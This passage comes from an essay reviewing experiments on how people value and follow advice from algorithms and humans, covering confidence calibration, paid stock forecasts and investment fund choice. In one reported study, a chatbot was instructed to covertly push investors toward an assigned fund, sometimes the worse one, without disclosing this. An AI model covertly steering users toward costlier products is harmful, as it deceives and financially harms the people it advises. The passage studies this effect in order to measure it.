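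About 82% of participants who had seen only human forecasts or only dice chose the AI for the last round, compared with 57% of those who had already seen 24 AI sequences, although the sequences were identical in all the groups. Curiosity could explain some of this difference, since the first two groups had not yet seen the AI's forecasts.

### Advisers with a stated confidence

Advice often comes with a stated confidence, such as "90% sure", which gives people something to judge besides the source and can be useful or misleading. In *When Does Advisor Confidence Improve Decisions?*, Chevrier and Massoni (2026) compared human and algorithmic advisers in a controlled experiment on taking advice, and separated two qualities of stated confidence.

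Discrimination means that an adviser's confidence is higher when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Calibration means that average confidence matches average accuracy. An adviser can have either without the other. Suppose three advisers and a participant working alone are each right on 60% of questions overall. A correct answer pays 100 pence, and the participant follows an adviser whenever the stated confidence is above 60%.

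| Adviser | Stated confidence | How often the advice is right | Participant's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination, calibrated | 60% on every question | 60% on every question | 60p |
| Good discrimination, calibrated | 90% on half, 30% on the rest | 90% and 30% | 75p |
| Good discrimination, overconfident | 99% on half, 70% on the rest | 90% and 30% | 60p |

In the first row, perfect calibration doesn't help the participant, because the confidence number never shows which advice to take. In the second row, the participant takes the advice on the questions where it is good and relies on their own answer elsewhere, which earns 15 pence more. The third adviser knows as much as the second, but a participant who takes 70% at face value follows it on every question and gains nothing. Someone who noticed that 70% is low confidence for this adviser, and followed only the advice marked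 99%, would earn the full 75 pence.

Chevrier and Massoni found that discrimination was the main influence on whether people took advice and on how accurate they were afterwards. Calibration mattered less. This suggests that many people attend to whether an adviser is more or less sure than usual and don't simply believe the stated confidence, which is good news for users of overconfident systems.

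The source mattered in only one case, when discrimination was high and the advice was overconfident. Participants were then more likely to follow an algorithm than an equally overconfident human. In this case, shown in the third row of the table, the extra following can help or hurt depending on the question. Following advice marked 99% raises expected pay on a question from 60 to 90 pence, while following advice marked 70% lowers it from 60 to 30. If participants follow both kinds of advice more often by the same amount, the gains and losses cancel out in this example. They lose money only if most of the extra following is of advice marked 70%.

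In every other condition, people treated the human and the algorithm alike, so the source had a much weaker effect than in *Algorithm Credulity*. A plausible reason is that people also saw how confident the adviser was on each question, so they had less need of the label "algorithm" to work out what kind of adviser would make a strange forecast.

Participants who were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones took advice more cautiously, probably because they knew which questions they could handle alone. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy relied more on the adviser's stated confidence. This helped them when the adviser's confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, and hurt them when it was miscalibrated. People with well-calibrated confidence may expect the same of an adviser, which would make them easier to mislead.

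An overconfident AI can mislead people even if they would respond the same way to a person. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even if the recommendations were wrong. When the AI expressed less confidence than its accuracy justified, people rejected correct recommendations. Participants also rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high. Chevrier and Massoni found that people followed human and algorithmic advisers equally in most conditions, so a confident person who was wrong would probably have misled many of the same participants.

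## Paying for stock forecasts from algorithms, experts and students

Nearly all the advice in the experiments described so far was free, so it could hurt participants only by making their decisions worse. Investors and patients often pay for advice, and they can lose money even on good advice if it costs more than it is worth. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026), Hanaki, Mao and colleagues measured this loss by selling participants stock forecasts from an algorithm, professional analysts or students.

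### The forecasting task

In the first experiment, 311 students at the University of Osaka studied charts of companies' share prices over 12 months and forecast each price 30 days after the chart ended. The companies belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and the charts covered periods between 2008 and 2018. The charts showed no names or dates, and every chart started at 100. After ten forecasts, participants stated how much they would pay for advice. They then forecast the same ten prices again, with the advice on the screen whenever they had bought it. They saw how well they had done only after these second forecasts, and then repeated the procedure with ten new charts.

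Each participant could buy forecasts from only one source and didn't know about the others. For 106 participants, the source was a machine-learning algorithm trained on the past prices of 83 leading companies. For another 103, it was the average forecast of 198 certified analysts in Japan, and for 102, it was the average forecast of 233 Osaka students. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) used the same algorithm, and the human forecasts come from *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2022). Hanaki and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate any of the forecasts were.

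Each forecast earned points according to its percentage error:

points = 20 − |forecast − actual price| / actual price × 100

A forecast that was 7% off earned 13 points, and one more than 20% off earned nothing. Participants also received 10 points per question to spend on advice, and kept whatever they didn't spend. At the end, the computer drew one of the four sets of ten forecasts, and participants earned 6 yen per point from that set, up to 1,800 yen, on top of a 500-yen fee.

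### Why it pays to state the true value

If people had to pay whatever they said the advice was worth, they would have a reason to understate its value. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, published in 1964, removes that reason. The buyer states their willingness to pay, which is the highest price they would accept, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated value, the buyer gets the advice and pays the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. In Osaka, stated values ran from 0 to 10 points in steps of 0.1. For every question, the computer drew a new price between 0.1 and 10, with all 100 prices equally likely.

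The stated value determines whether a participant buys the advice, but not the price they pay. Suppose the advice is worth 1 point to a participant. Stating 5 instead of 1 changes the outcome only when the price is between 1.1 and 5, and the participant then loses points by buying. Stating 0.5 changes the outcome only when the price is between 0.6 and 1, and the participant then misses a purchase that would have gained points or broken even. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people bid for weekly subscriptions to AI models, and the instructions include a similar explanation that bidding too low may lose them something they would have valued and bidding too high may make them overpay.

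As an invented example, take advice that cuts a participant's error by one percentage point, which the scoring rule makes worth exactly 1 point. A participant who states 5 buys the advice half the time, at prices from 0.1 to 5. The average price is 2.55, so each purchase loses 1.55 points. In general, if w is the stated value and v is what the advice is really worth,

expected gain per question = (w / 10) × (v − (w + 0.1) / 2)

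With v = 1, the results are:

| Stated value | Chance of buying | Average price paid | Gain per purchase | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.55 | +0.45 | +0.045 |
| 1.9 | 19% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.55 | −1.55 | −0.775 |
| 10 | 100% | 5.05 | −4.05 | −4.05 |

Stating the true value, 1, earns the most. Someone who states nearly twice that still breaks even, because the average price paid is only about half the stated value. Breaking even on purchases is therefore a sign of mild overvaluation.

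Hanaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to grasp. They told participants to ask themselves whether they would buy at 0.1, then at 0.2, and so on until the answer became no, and they tested everyone's understanding with a quiz. Someone who thinks they will pay the value they state has a reason to state too little, so that misunderstanding would not produce overpayment. But a participant with no idea of the right number may choose one near the middle of the scale from 0 to 10, which is far too high here. Everyone stated a value, including people who wanted no advice. By contrast, in a study of paying to delegate investment decisions, Holzmeister and colleagues (2023) asked only those who had already chosen to delegate.

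### What participants paid and what they got

The results for the first ten charts were:

| | Algorithm | Analysts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated value (points) | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Weight of advice after buying | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Change in forecast points after buying | +0.07 | +0.94 | +1.21 |
| Change after subtracting the price | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |

Before collecting data, Hanaki and colleagues predicted that participants would value the analysts' advice most. Participants instead put the highest value on the algorithm's advice, but the evidence that they valued it more than the analysts' is weak (p = .095), and the distributions of stated values in the two groups did not differ significantly. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (2024), the researchers wrote that participants valued the algorithm's advice "as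 much as" the experts', which is the safer reading. Participants clearly valued both more than the students' forecasts. About 20% of participants who could buy student forecasts stated a value of zero, compared with 8% for the analysts and 6% for the algorithm.

Buyers lost points on average with every source, and they lost the most per purchase with the algorithm. They lost more with it than with the analysts because its advice improved forecasts by 0.07 points, compared with 0.94 for the analysts' advice. The average price was about 3.1 points for both (the gap between the last two rows of the table).

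The higher stated value increased losses because participants bought advice more often. Because all prices are equally likely, an average stated value of 4.97 leads to a purchase on about 50% of questions, and one of 4.21 on about 42%. Over ten questions, participants lose roughly 15 points with the algorithm, 9 with the analysts and 4 with the students. If participants had bought the algorithm's advice only as often as others bought the analysts', they would have lost about 13 points. So about 4 points of the 6-point gap between the algorithm and analyst groups come from the algorithm's weaker forecasts, and about 2 from participants' greater willingness to buy them.

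Unlike in Logg and colleagues' and Chevrier and colleagues' experiments, the sources gave different advice, so the payoffs combine the effect of the label with real differences in quality. Those differences could easily have favored the algorithm instead. On the first ten charts, the algorithm's forecasts would have earned an average of 12.9 points, the analysts' 14.0 and the students' 14.4, but ten charts are too few to show that this algorithm is a worse forecaster in general. The first task is the cleanest test of the label because participants stated how much they valued the forecasts before seeing any results.

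The algorithm didn't help because participants' own first forecasts also earned about 12.9 points. Buyers gave its advice a weight of 0.8, so they mostly replaced their own forecast with another that was equally good. Averaging two equally good forecasts often improves accuracy because separate errors partly cancel, but here the same market surprises caused errors in all the forecasts.

The stated values were also optimistic. Unaided forecasts earned 12.9 points out of 20, so even perfect foresight would have added only 7.1. Someone willing to pay up to 5 points for the algorithm's forecast was in effect expecting it to recover about 70% of the points they were losing. Hanaki and colleagues also estimated the highest stated value at which purchases would not lose points on average. It was 1.94 for the analysts, 1.11 for the students and zero for the algorithm, so average stated values were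 too high for all three.

In the second task, participants' stated values stayed at almost the same levels and in the same order, even though they had seen their scores and the prices they had paid. They again lost the most on the algorithm. A high value was easier to justify at the start for a participant who expected a lot from machine learning, since nobody had told them how accurate the algorithm was.

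### Plainer descriptions and fuller feedback

The design of the first experiment may have encouraged participants to overpay. The descriptions of the algorithm's training and the analysts' qualifications sounded impressive. Participants who never bought advice never saw any, so some may have paid out of curiosity. Participants were also spending points they had not earned. Hanaki and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in February 2026 with 201 participants and only two sources, the algorithm and the analysts. About half of each group read the full description and the rest read a shorter one.

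Participants went through 20 rounds and stated a new value in each. After every round, whether or not they had bought the advice, they saw the advice, the actual price, the points that each forecast had earned, what they would have gained by copying the advice, and the change in their payoff after subtracting any price paid. They earned the 10 points they could spend on advice by dragging 20 sliders to the right position. A point was now worth 60 yen, but only one forecast out of 40 counted for payment. In the first experiment, a point was worth 6 yen and each set of forecasts had a one-in-four chance of counting, so the average value of a point was 1.5 yen in both experiments.

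Participants with the full descriptions were willing to pay an average of 3.03 points for the algorithm's forecasts and 3.75 for the analysts' in the first round, down from 4.97 and 4.21 in the first experiment, so the algorithm's lead had disappeared. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that participants were less curious and more careful with points they had worked for. Several features of the experiment changed at once, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them mattered.

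The longer descriptions did not increase stated values for either source, which shows that details about training data add little. But even the short description of the algorithm said it was "crafted to predict future stock prices", so the experiment does not show how much people would pay for a forecast from an algorithm with no stated purpose.

Participants now followed the analysts more closely than the algorithm. They gave the analysts' advice a weight of 0.77 and the algorithm's 0.59 with the full descriptions, and 0.71 and 0.62 with the short ones. The analysts' advice also improved forecasts more, so the difference was at least in the right direction.

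Repeated feedback lowered stated values slowly, by about 0.04 points a round for the algorithm and 0.03 for the analysts. At that rate, a participant who started at 3 points for the algorithm would need about 50 rounds to come down to 1. In the first ten rounds, advice from both sources improved forecasts, but the improvement was worth less than the advice cost. In the last ten, the algorithm's advice no longer measurably improved forecasts, and buyers' losses grew.

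One reason participants learned slowly is that they seem to have considered whether the algorithm's advice had helped, but not whether it had helped enough to justify the price. They raised their stated value for the algorithm by about 0.16 points for each extra point of accuracy that they had gained from buying its advice in earlier rounds. The net benefit, which subtracts the price, had no such effect.

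Noise explains some of the rest. Suppose the benefit of advice averages 1 point but varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 4. After 20 rounds, a participant who has seen every result can estimate the average with a standard error of 4/√20, or about 0.9 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a benefit of 1 point from none, but precise enough to rule out a benefit of 5. Noise can therefore explain why someone keeps paying a point or two, but not why someone keeps offering half of the scale.

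### Forecasting prices that barely anyone can forecast

According to the efficient market hypothesis, share prices already reflect all available information, so a chart of past prices can't help predict future ones. Hanaki and colleagues point out that anyone who believed this should have refused to pay for any of the advice. Many people don't believe it, and in earlier experiments that the paper cites, participants expected to predict price movements even after learning that the movements were random.

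If the hypothesis is roughly right, a sensible forecast for a month ahead is the last price on the chart, which participants could see on the screen. Hanaki and colleagues list the actual prices, so this forecast can be scored. It would have averaged 14.1 points on the first ten charts and 15.3 on the second ten. The average forecasts of the 198 professional analysts would have scored about the same, at 14.0 and 15.3, and the algorithm's forecasts would have scored slightly lower.

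The second experiment used the same 20 charts in a different order, and the same calculation shows how participants' own first forecasts compared:

| Average points | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast, algorithm group | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| First forecast, analyst group | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Copying the last price | 14.2 | 15.2 |

Hanaki and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit of advice in later rounds to participants' own forecasts improving, which is partly right. Unaided scores rose by about two points, but copying the last price also earned one point more in the later rounds, largely because the earlier rounds included a share that jumped 29% in a month. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from easier charts. The other half looks like real learning, since participants closed more than half of the gap between their own forecasts and the last price.

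Whether a purchase was a mistake depends on what the buyer would have done otherwise. A participant who would have copied the last price had nothing to gain from any of the three sources and should have stated zero. Most participants didn't copy it. Their own forecasts in the first task were more than a point worse than the analysts', so the analysts' advice was worth roughly 1 point to them, and buying it for 0.5 would have been a good deal. Using the last price would have been better still, because it was just as good and free. Overlooking it was their most expensive mistake, and they would have made it even without an adviser.

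### Overpaying and overreliance

The first experiment shows only a little overreliance on the algorithm in the narrow sense of following advice that makes decisions worse. Buyers' forecasts improved by 0.07 points after they saw the algorithm's advice, while participants who had not bought it improved by 0.50 points just from looking at the charts again. If the advice caused this difference, following it lost buyers about 0.4 points, compared with the 3.1 points they paid for it. The 0.4 is uncertain because the difference was only marginally significant and people who valued advice highly were more likely to be buyers.

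Participants also gave the algorithm's advice about the same weight as the analysts'. Nearly all of the loss arose earlier, when they decided what the advice was worth, so a researcher who had given the advice away would have found almost no loss from relying on AI.

Paying too much for an AI's help could reasonably be called overreliance too, on the view that it comes from an inflated belief about what the AI can do, the same belief that leads people to follow bad advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses the same random-price method to measure how far people rely on an AI tool. Participants bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that pays $0.50 if they succeed, so a bid of $0.25 implies that they think they have at least an even chance of success.

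The Osaka results only partly fit that view. In the first experiment, people who stated higher values did not give the advice more weight. In the second, they gave more weight to the algorithm's advice but not to the analysts', and the link was modest, at about 0.03 more weight per point of stated value. Willingness to pay and weight of advice therefore measure partly different things, and overpayment is better treated as a separate cost of overvaluing AI than as proof that people follow its advice too much.

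Tse and colleagues found stronger evidence of overreliance in the narrow sense, using free advice and the same forecasting task. They told their 288 participants that the algorithm missed the actual price by an average of either about 4.9% or about 18.4%. Among participants who had not practised the task, reliance on the two algorithms did not differ significantly. Those who had practised relied less on both, but they still gave the bad algorithm some weight when they could work out that they were better forecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate than if they had ignored it. The study had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have relied as much on an equally bad analyst. An older result suggests that they might have relied on one more. According to Hanaki and colleagues, Önkal and colleagues (2009) found that participants relied less on stock forecasts labelled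 as coming from a statistical method than on identical forecasts labelled as coming from a human expert.

The sums at stake in Osaka were small. A purchase from the algorithm lost about 3 points, an average loss of less than 5 yen given the chance of being paid for that set of forecasts. Average earnings were 1,884 yen in the algorithm group, 1,907 in the analyst group and 1,921 in the student group. Some participants may therefore not have thought hard about the price, and larger stakes might have made them more careful.

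The same overvaluation could cost buyers more outside the laboratory, where prices aren't set at random. In the invented example, someone who values 1 point's worth of advice at 5 points loses an average of 1.55 points per purchase, because the random price is usually well below 5. A seller who knew what the buyer was willing to pay could charge the full 5 points, and the buyer would lose 4. Competition between sellers would reduce the price and the buyer's loss, even if the buyer never learned what the advice was worth.

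## Choosing an investment fund with a chatbot or a human adviser

In the Osaka experiment, nobody earned more when a buyer followed the forecasts. Real financial advisers often earn a commission on what their clients buy, and a bank can now instruct a chatbot to promote particular products to all its customers at once. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured how such advice affects investors' choices. The online experiment ran in April and May 2026 and had 3,700 participants. Of these, 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or a bank.

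Each investor chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which would pay less than the other whatever the market did. Economists call the lower-paying fund a dominated option, and choosing it is always a mistake.

### How the fees create a dominated option

Investors received 100 ECU (the experiment's currency), worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. At the start, they chose an amount from 15 to 100 ECU to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%, for an average gain of 18% per period.

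Only after fixing this amount did investors learn the exact fees. Fund A took 2 ECU from each contribution and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 ECU from each contribution and 3% of the final value. Let x be the amount invested per period, and let G be the sum that one ECU per period grows to by the end. Then

payout from fund A = 0.91 × (x − 2) × G

payout from fund B = 0.97 × (x − 6) × G

Both funds track the same index, so G cancels out of the comparison. Fund A pays more if 0.91 × (x − 2) > 0.97 × (x − 6), which simplifies to 0.06x < 4, or x below about 66.7 ECU per period. Fund B is therefore the dominated option for anyone who invests 66 ECU or less, and fund A is for anyone who invests 67 or more.

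The benchmark needs no assumption about attitudes to risk. A cautious person may reasonably put only 15 ECU into the index, and a bold one all 100. But whatever the amount, neither has any reason to prefer the fund that pays less, because it pays less both after six rises in a row and after six falls.

A shortcut is to convert the commission to a percentage of the contribution and add the management fee. For a contribution of 100 ECU, the total is 11% for fund A and 9% for fund B. For 50 ECU, it is 13% for fund A and 15% for fund B. With these fees, the shortcut always leads to the right fund.

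Few investors seem to have based their choice on whether they had invested at least 67 ECU, the point from which fund B was better. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and over a third made a certain loss. Fund B was chosen by 87.7% of those who should have chosen it, but only 28.1% of those who should have chosen fund A did so, which means most people chose fund B whatever they had invested. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people chose the lower management fee, which resembles the headline cost of a real fund. These percentages imply that about 60% of the unadvised investors had put in 67 ECU or more, so investors did only about four points better than if they had all chosen fund B.

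### What the advisers changed

Three hundred investors chose alone. The others had to send an adviser one to ten messages before choosing. Each adviser was randomly assigned to promote fund A or fund B, so about half of the advice was good.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It was instructed to steer undecided investors subtly towards the assigned fund, stick to that fund, never mention the assignment, and answer in at most three short sentences. It was presented to one group simply as an AI adviser and to another as their bank's chatbot. In the bank group, a participant playing the bank earned £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned fund. A third group talked to another participant, who earned the same commission for a successful recommendation. In a smaller fourth group, the advisers were people who had listed financial adviser as their job on Prolific, the website that supplied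 the participants.

The share of investors who chose the better fund was:

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |
| No advice | 63.7% | 63.7% | – |

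Bad advice lowered the share of good choices by 15 percentage points when it came from a paid amateur and by 28.5 when it came from the bank's chatbot, so about half of the harm from the chatbot's bad advice would have occurred with a person too. Good advice raised the share by 16 points when it came from the amateur and by 26 when it came from the chatbot. Both differences between the chatbot and the amateur are statistically significant.

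Investors resisted bad advice more than good advice, whether it came from the bank's chatbot or the lay adviser. The chatbot's good advice changed the minds of roughly 72% of those who would have chosen wrongly alone, while its bad advice changed the minds of 45% of those who would have chosen correctly. For the lay adviser, the figures were 45% and 23%. These percentages assume that advice never pushed anyone towards the fund it didn't recommend. Investors could therefore tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent, but the chatbot was persuasive enough that its bad advice still misled many of them.

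Because the advisers promoted each fund about equally often, good and bad advice nearly cancelled out. Averaging the two columns gives 61% good choices with the neutral chatbot, 63% with the bank's and 64% with the lay adviser, compared with 64% without advice. In practice the balance depends on how often an adviser's interests match the investor's. If the bank's chatbot promotes the better fund in a share q of cases, then

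share of good choices = 35.2% + q × 54.8 points

This exceeds the 63.7% achieved without advice when q is above 52%, and exceeds what the lay adviser would achieve at the same q when q is above 58%. If a bank earns commission only on the worse fund, q is zero, and its customers would do better with a lay adviser on commission and better still with no adviser.

Bad advice mostly harmed investors who would have chosen well without it. Investors who put in 67 ECU or more were more financially literate on average, and their share of good choices fell from 87.7% to 70.5% when a lay adviser promoted the worse fund and to about 48% when either chatbot did. Investors who put in less mostly chose badly anyway, so bad advice could do them little harm, but good advice from the bank's chatbot raised their share of good choices from 28.1% to 85.6%.

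### Disclosing the bank's interest

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot than of the neutral one, because they had told those using the bank's chatbot that the bank's bonus depended on the choice of fund. They found no detectable difference. Investors chose the better fund 2.8 percentage points more often with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one when the chatbot promoted that fund, and 0.8 points more often when it promoted the other. The estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of 4 points, so the disclosure may have reduced the damage from promoting the worse fund by as much as 9 points, or increased it by as much as 7.

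The disclosure was also weak because it did not tell investors how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. They could protect themselves only by discounting everything the chatbot wrote, which would have hurt them whenever the advice was good. Naming the fund might help more, but Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products, and an explicit notice of the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

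In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that openness about the use of AI is not enough, and that the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it are what matter. The experiment supports this, since investors in both chatbot groups knew they were talking to an AI, and changing which fund the chatbot promoted still moved their choices by more than 50 points. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms screen for dominated products before a chatbot can recommend them. Customer complaints would be a poor substitute for this screening, because badly advised investors were still fairly satisfied. On a five-point scale, users of the neutral chatbot rated its advice 4.08 on average when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one.

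### What the wrong fund costs

An investor who puts in 100 ECU per period keeps 0.91 × 98 = 89.18 ECU of each contribution with fund A and 0.97 × 94 = 91.18 with fund B. The gap of 2 ECU is about 2.2%. With mean growth of 18%, one ECU per period grows to an average of

1.18 + 1.18² + … + 1.18⁶ ≈ 11.14 ECU

so the expected loss is 2 × 11.14, or about 22 ECU, which is worth roughly 6 pence. The loss would be 2 pence if the index fell in all six periods and 8 pence if it rose in all six. The same calculation for other amounts gives:

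| Invested per period | Kept with fund A | Kept with fund B | Better fund | Expected loss from the wrong fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ECU | 11.83 | 8.73 | A | 8.6p |
| 40 ECU | 34.58 | 32.98 | A | 4.5p |
| 66 ECU | 58.24 | 58.20 | A | 0.1p |
| 67 ECU | 59.15 | 59.17 | B | 0.1p |
| 80 ECU | 70.98 | 71.78 | B | 2.2p |
| 100 ECU | 89.18 | 91.18 | B | 5.6p |

The share of good choices counts every wrong choice equally, although a wrong choice costs almost 9 pence at one end of the table and a tenth of a penny in the middle. Investors were more likely to choose well when more was at stake, by about 0.4 percentage points for each additional ECU of distance from the cutoff.

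To estimate roughly what bad advice cost, suppose that everyone who should have chosen fund B had invested the full 100 ECU and made mistakes at that group's average rate. When the bank's chatbot promoted fund A, it raised the error rate from 12.3% to 52.1%. At 5.57 pence per mistake, this cost each investor an average of 0.398 × 5.57 = 2.22 pence. The lay adviser raised the error rate to 29.5%, which cost 0.96 pence. The source effect is the difference, −1.26 pence. These investors could expect to earn about £2.54 from the right fund, so the chatbot made mistakes about four times as common but reduced expected pay by less than 1%.

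Errors can be common while losses are small because both funds track the same index, so someone who picks the wrong one loses only the difference in fees. The amount invested affected payoffs far more. Investing 100 ECU per period in the right fund had an expected payoff of £2.54, compared with £1.60 for investing 15 ECU. A chatbot that discouraged people from investing could have cost them up to 94 pence on average, but calling that a mistake would require knowing how much risk they wanted. Including a dominated fund makes errors easy to identify, but it limits the experiment to errors about fees.

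Small stakes may also have produced some of the errors. An investor could gain at most 9 pence from careful arithmetic, in a session that took about 14 minutes and paid £4.46 on average. The adviser's commission of £2.50 was about 45 times the loss to someone who put 100 ECU into the wrong fund. Investors didn't know these amounts, but a generous one who guessed that the adviser earned a commission on the recommended fund might have chosen it as a favour. Such favours can't explain the results for the neutral chatbot, because nobody earned a bonus from its recommendations. They may have helped the lay advisers, in which case the neutral chatbot's advantage in persuasion is larger than it appears in the table of choices.

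Greubel and colleagues argue that dominated funds do far more harm over long horizons. Real funds charge fees every year, so a difference of a fraction of a percentage point adds up to a substantial loss over 30 years or more. Their experiment can't show this effect because the management fee was charged only once, at the end. With 60 periods instead of six, fund A would still cost someone investing 100 ECU about 2.2% of the payout.

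The loss from higher annual fees grows over time. In an invented example, someone saves £1,000 at the end of every year for 30 years, either in a fund that grows by 5% a year after fees or in one that tracks the same index but grows by 4.5%. They end up with about £66,400 in the cheaper fund and £61,000 in the more expensive one, a gap of £5,400 or 8%. If a chatbot led 40 more savers in every hundred to choose the more expensive fund, as the bank's chatbot did among investors above the cutoff, the average loss would be around £2,200 per saver. The increase may be smaller than 40 in a hundred, because people with this much at stake might compare the fees more carefully or ask a second adviser.

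### Better arguments or a more trusted source

The chatbots moved investors further than the human advisers did, but the experiment can't show why. The chatbots and the advisers wrote their own messages, so their arguments differed as well as their labels, unlike in the experiments that gave identical advice under two labels. Greubel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the label alone caused the difference.

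The researchers searched the transcripts for an explanation of the gap in success, pooling the two chatbot groups and the two human groups. The number of messages did not differ significantly, and investors most often sent one. Chatbots and human advisers made clear recommendations at similar rates and argued mainly from the fees, which came up in 90.8% of chatbot conversations and 80.5% of human ones. The chatbots' messages were longer and more analytical, while the human advisers' messages were easier to read and more positive in tone. None of these differences explained the gap.

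A general persuasiveness score explained more of the gap in success between chatbots and people. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate every conversation from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human, and instructed it to ignore the investor's reactions. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the people 4.73. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. After adjusting for the score, the gap shrank from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2 and was no longer significant. With further adjustments for language style, it was 6.3 percentage points and significant again.

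This suggests that the chatbots won partly by arguing better, but the evidence is limited. GPT-5 mini rated conversations in which it had also written the chatbots' side, and it may rate its own style of writing more highly. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results as the rater, which makes this bias less likely, although language models may favor similar prose. The analysis is also correlational. Investors who arrive with clear questions may both get better answers from an adviser and be more willing to accept them.

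The choice of comparison also favored the chatbots. When Greubel and colleagues gave the model 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts and asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of cases. The lay advisers came from the same website as the investors, more than a third of whom chose the worse fund without advice, so many advisers probably couldn't tell whether they were promoting the better fund or explain its advantage. Human advisers could also give honest advice and forgo the commission, whereas the chatbot's instructions ruled that out. If some did, the human advisers' bad advice would have looked less persuasive than a determined salesperson's.

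The professional advisers are a fairer comparison, and their results were closer to the chatbots'. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined. That difference is not significant, and its margin of error is roughly ten points because this part of the professional group had only about 100 investors. When professionals promoted the better fund, the share of investors choosing it was 6.4 points lower than with the chatbots, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The data are therefore compatible with professionals doing as much harm as the chatbots, or noticeably less.

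Greubel and colleagues also ran the groups one after another, mostly because they had to pair investors with live partners. As a result, the groups differed in make-up, with 38% of the unadvised investors coming from Africa, compared with 16% of those with a lay adviser. Adjusting for such characteristics barely changed the results, and the fund each adviser promoted was chosen at random. The finding that all the advisers moved choices toward the promoted fund is therefore more certain than the exact differences between the advisers' effects.

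No group received a chatbot that was free to choose which fund to recommend. If the model behind the 99% result had advised investors this way, and had argued as effectively for its own choice as it did for an assigned one, close to 90% of them would have chosen the better fund, far more than did so alone.

### Portfolio advice without a certain mistake

Other experiments on investment advice help to separate the effect of the adviser's label from the effect of the advice itself. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes an online trial in which Canadians read a sound or unsound suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool, then divided a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, fixed income and cash. People followed the human and the AI about equally closely. They followed the human with the tool slightly more closely,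 but the difference was not statistically significant. Unsound suggestions affected their choices regardless of the source.

In the trial's first wave, the unsound suggestion put 20% into cash, which was about what people chose anyway, so they appeared to follow bad advice more closely than good. The researchers ran a second wave about three months later, with the same share of cash in both suggestions and a control group that received no suggestion. The money was imaginary in both waves, which limits what the results can show about costs.

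*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with real incentives, in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose their adviser, a majority picked the professional. If the label "ChatGPT" alone had made people more willing to follow advice, they should have preferred ChatGPT here too. Merkle concludes that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. This fits the idea that much of the chatbots' success in the fund experiment came from what they wrote.

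Merkle also found that participants' preference for AI advice weakened when they saw interim results for their investments, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation. Such feedback may mislead investors about AI or human advice. The fund experiment avoided this problem by having participants make a single choice.

Adding reasons doesn't always make advice more persuasive, however. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then to reconsider after an aggressive or conservative recommendation from an AI. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios, and adding a short rationale had no detectable effect. A fixed paragraph of reasons may persuade less than a chatbot that answers the investor's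 own question. Most participants were also willing to revise their portfolios anyway (81% did so).

Choi and colleagues had no human-adviser arm, and their two recommendations led to portfolios with different expected returns and different risks. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, did not differ detectably between the groups. An employee whom the AI moved to a riskier portfolio could expect a higher return but also faced more risk, and we can't tell how much that change helped or harmed the employee without knowing how they feel about risk.

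## Accuracy lost to wrong AI answers, with and without a human comparison

When a question has one correct answer, a wrong answer is a loss for anyone who wants to be right, whatever their attitude to risk. Two projects from 2026 gave people wrong answers from an AI and compared their accuracy with that of people working alone. Both found large losses, but neither included a group that got the same answers from a person.

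### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

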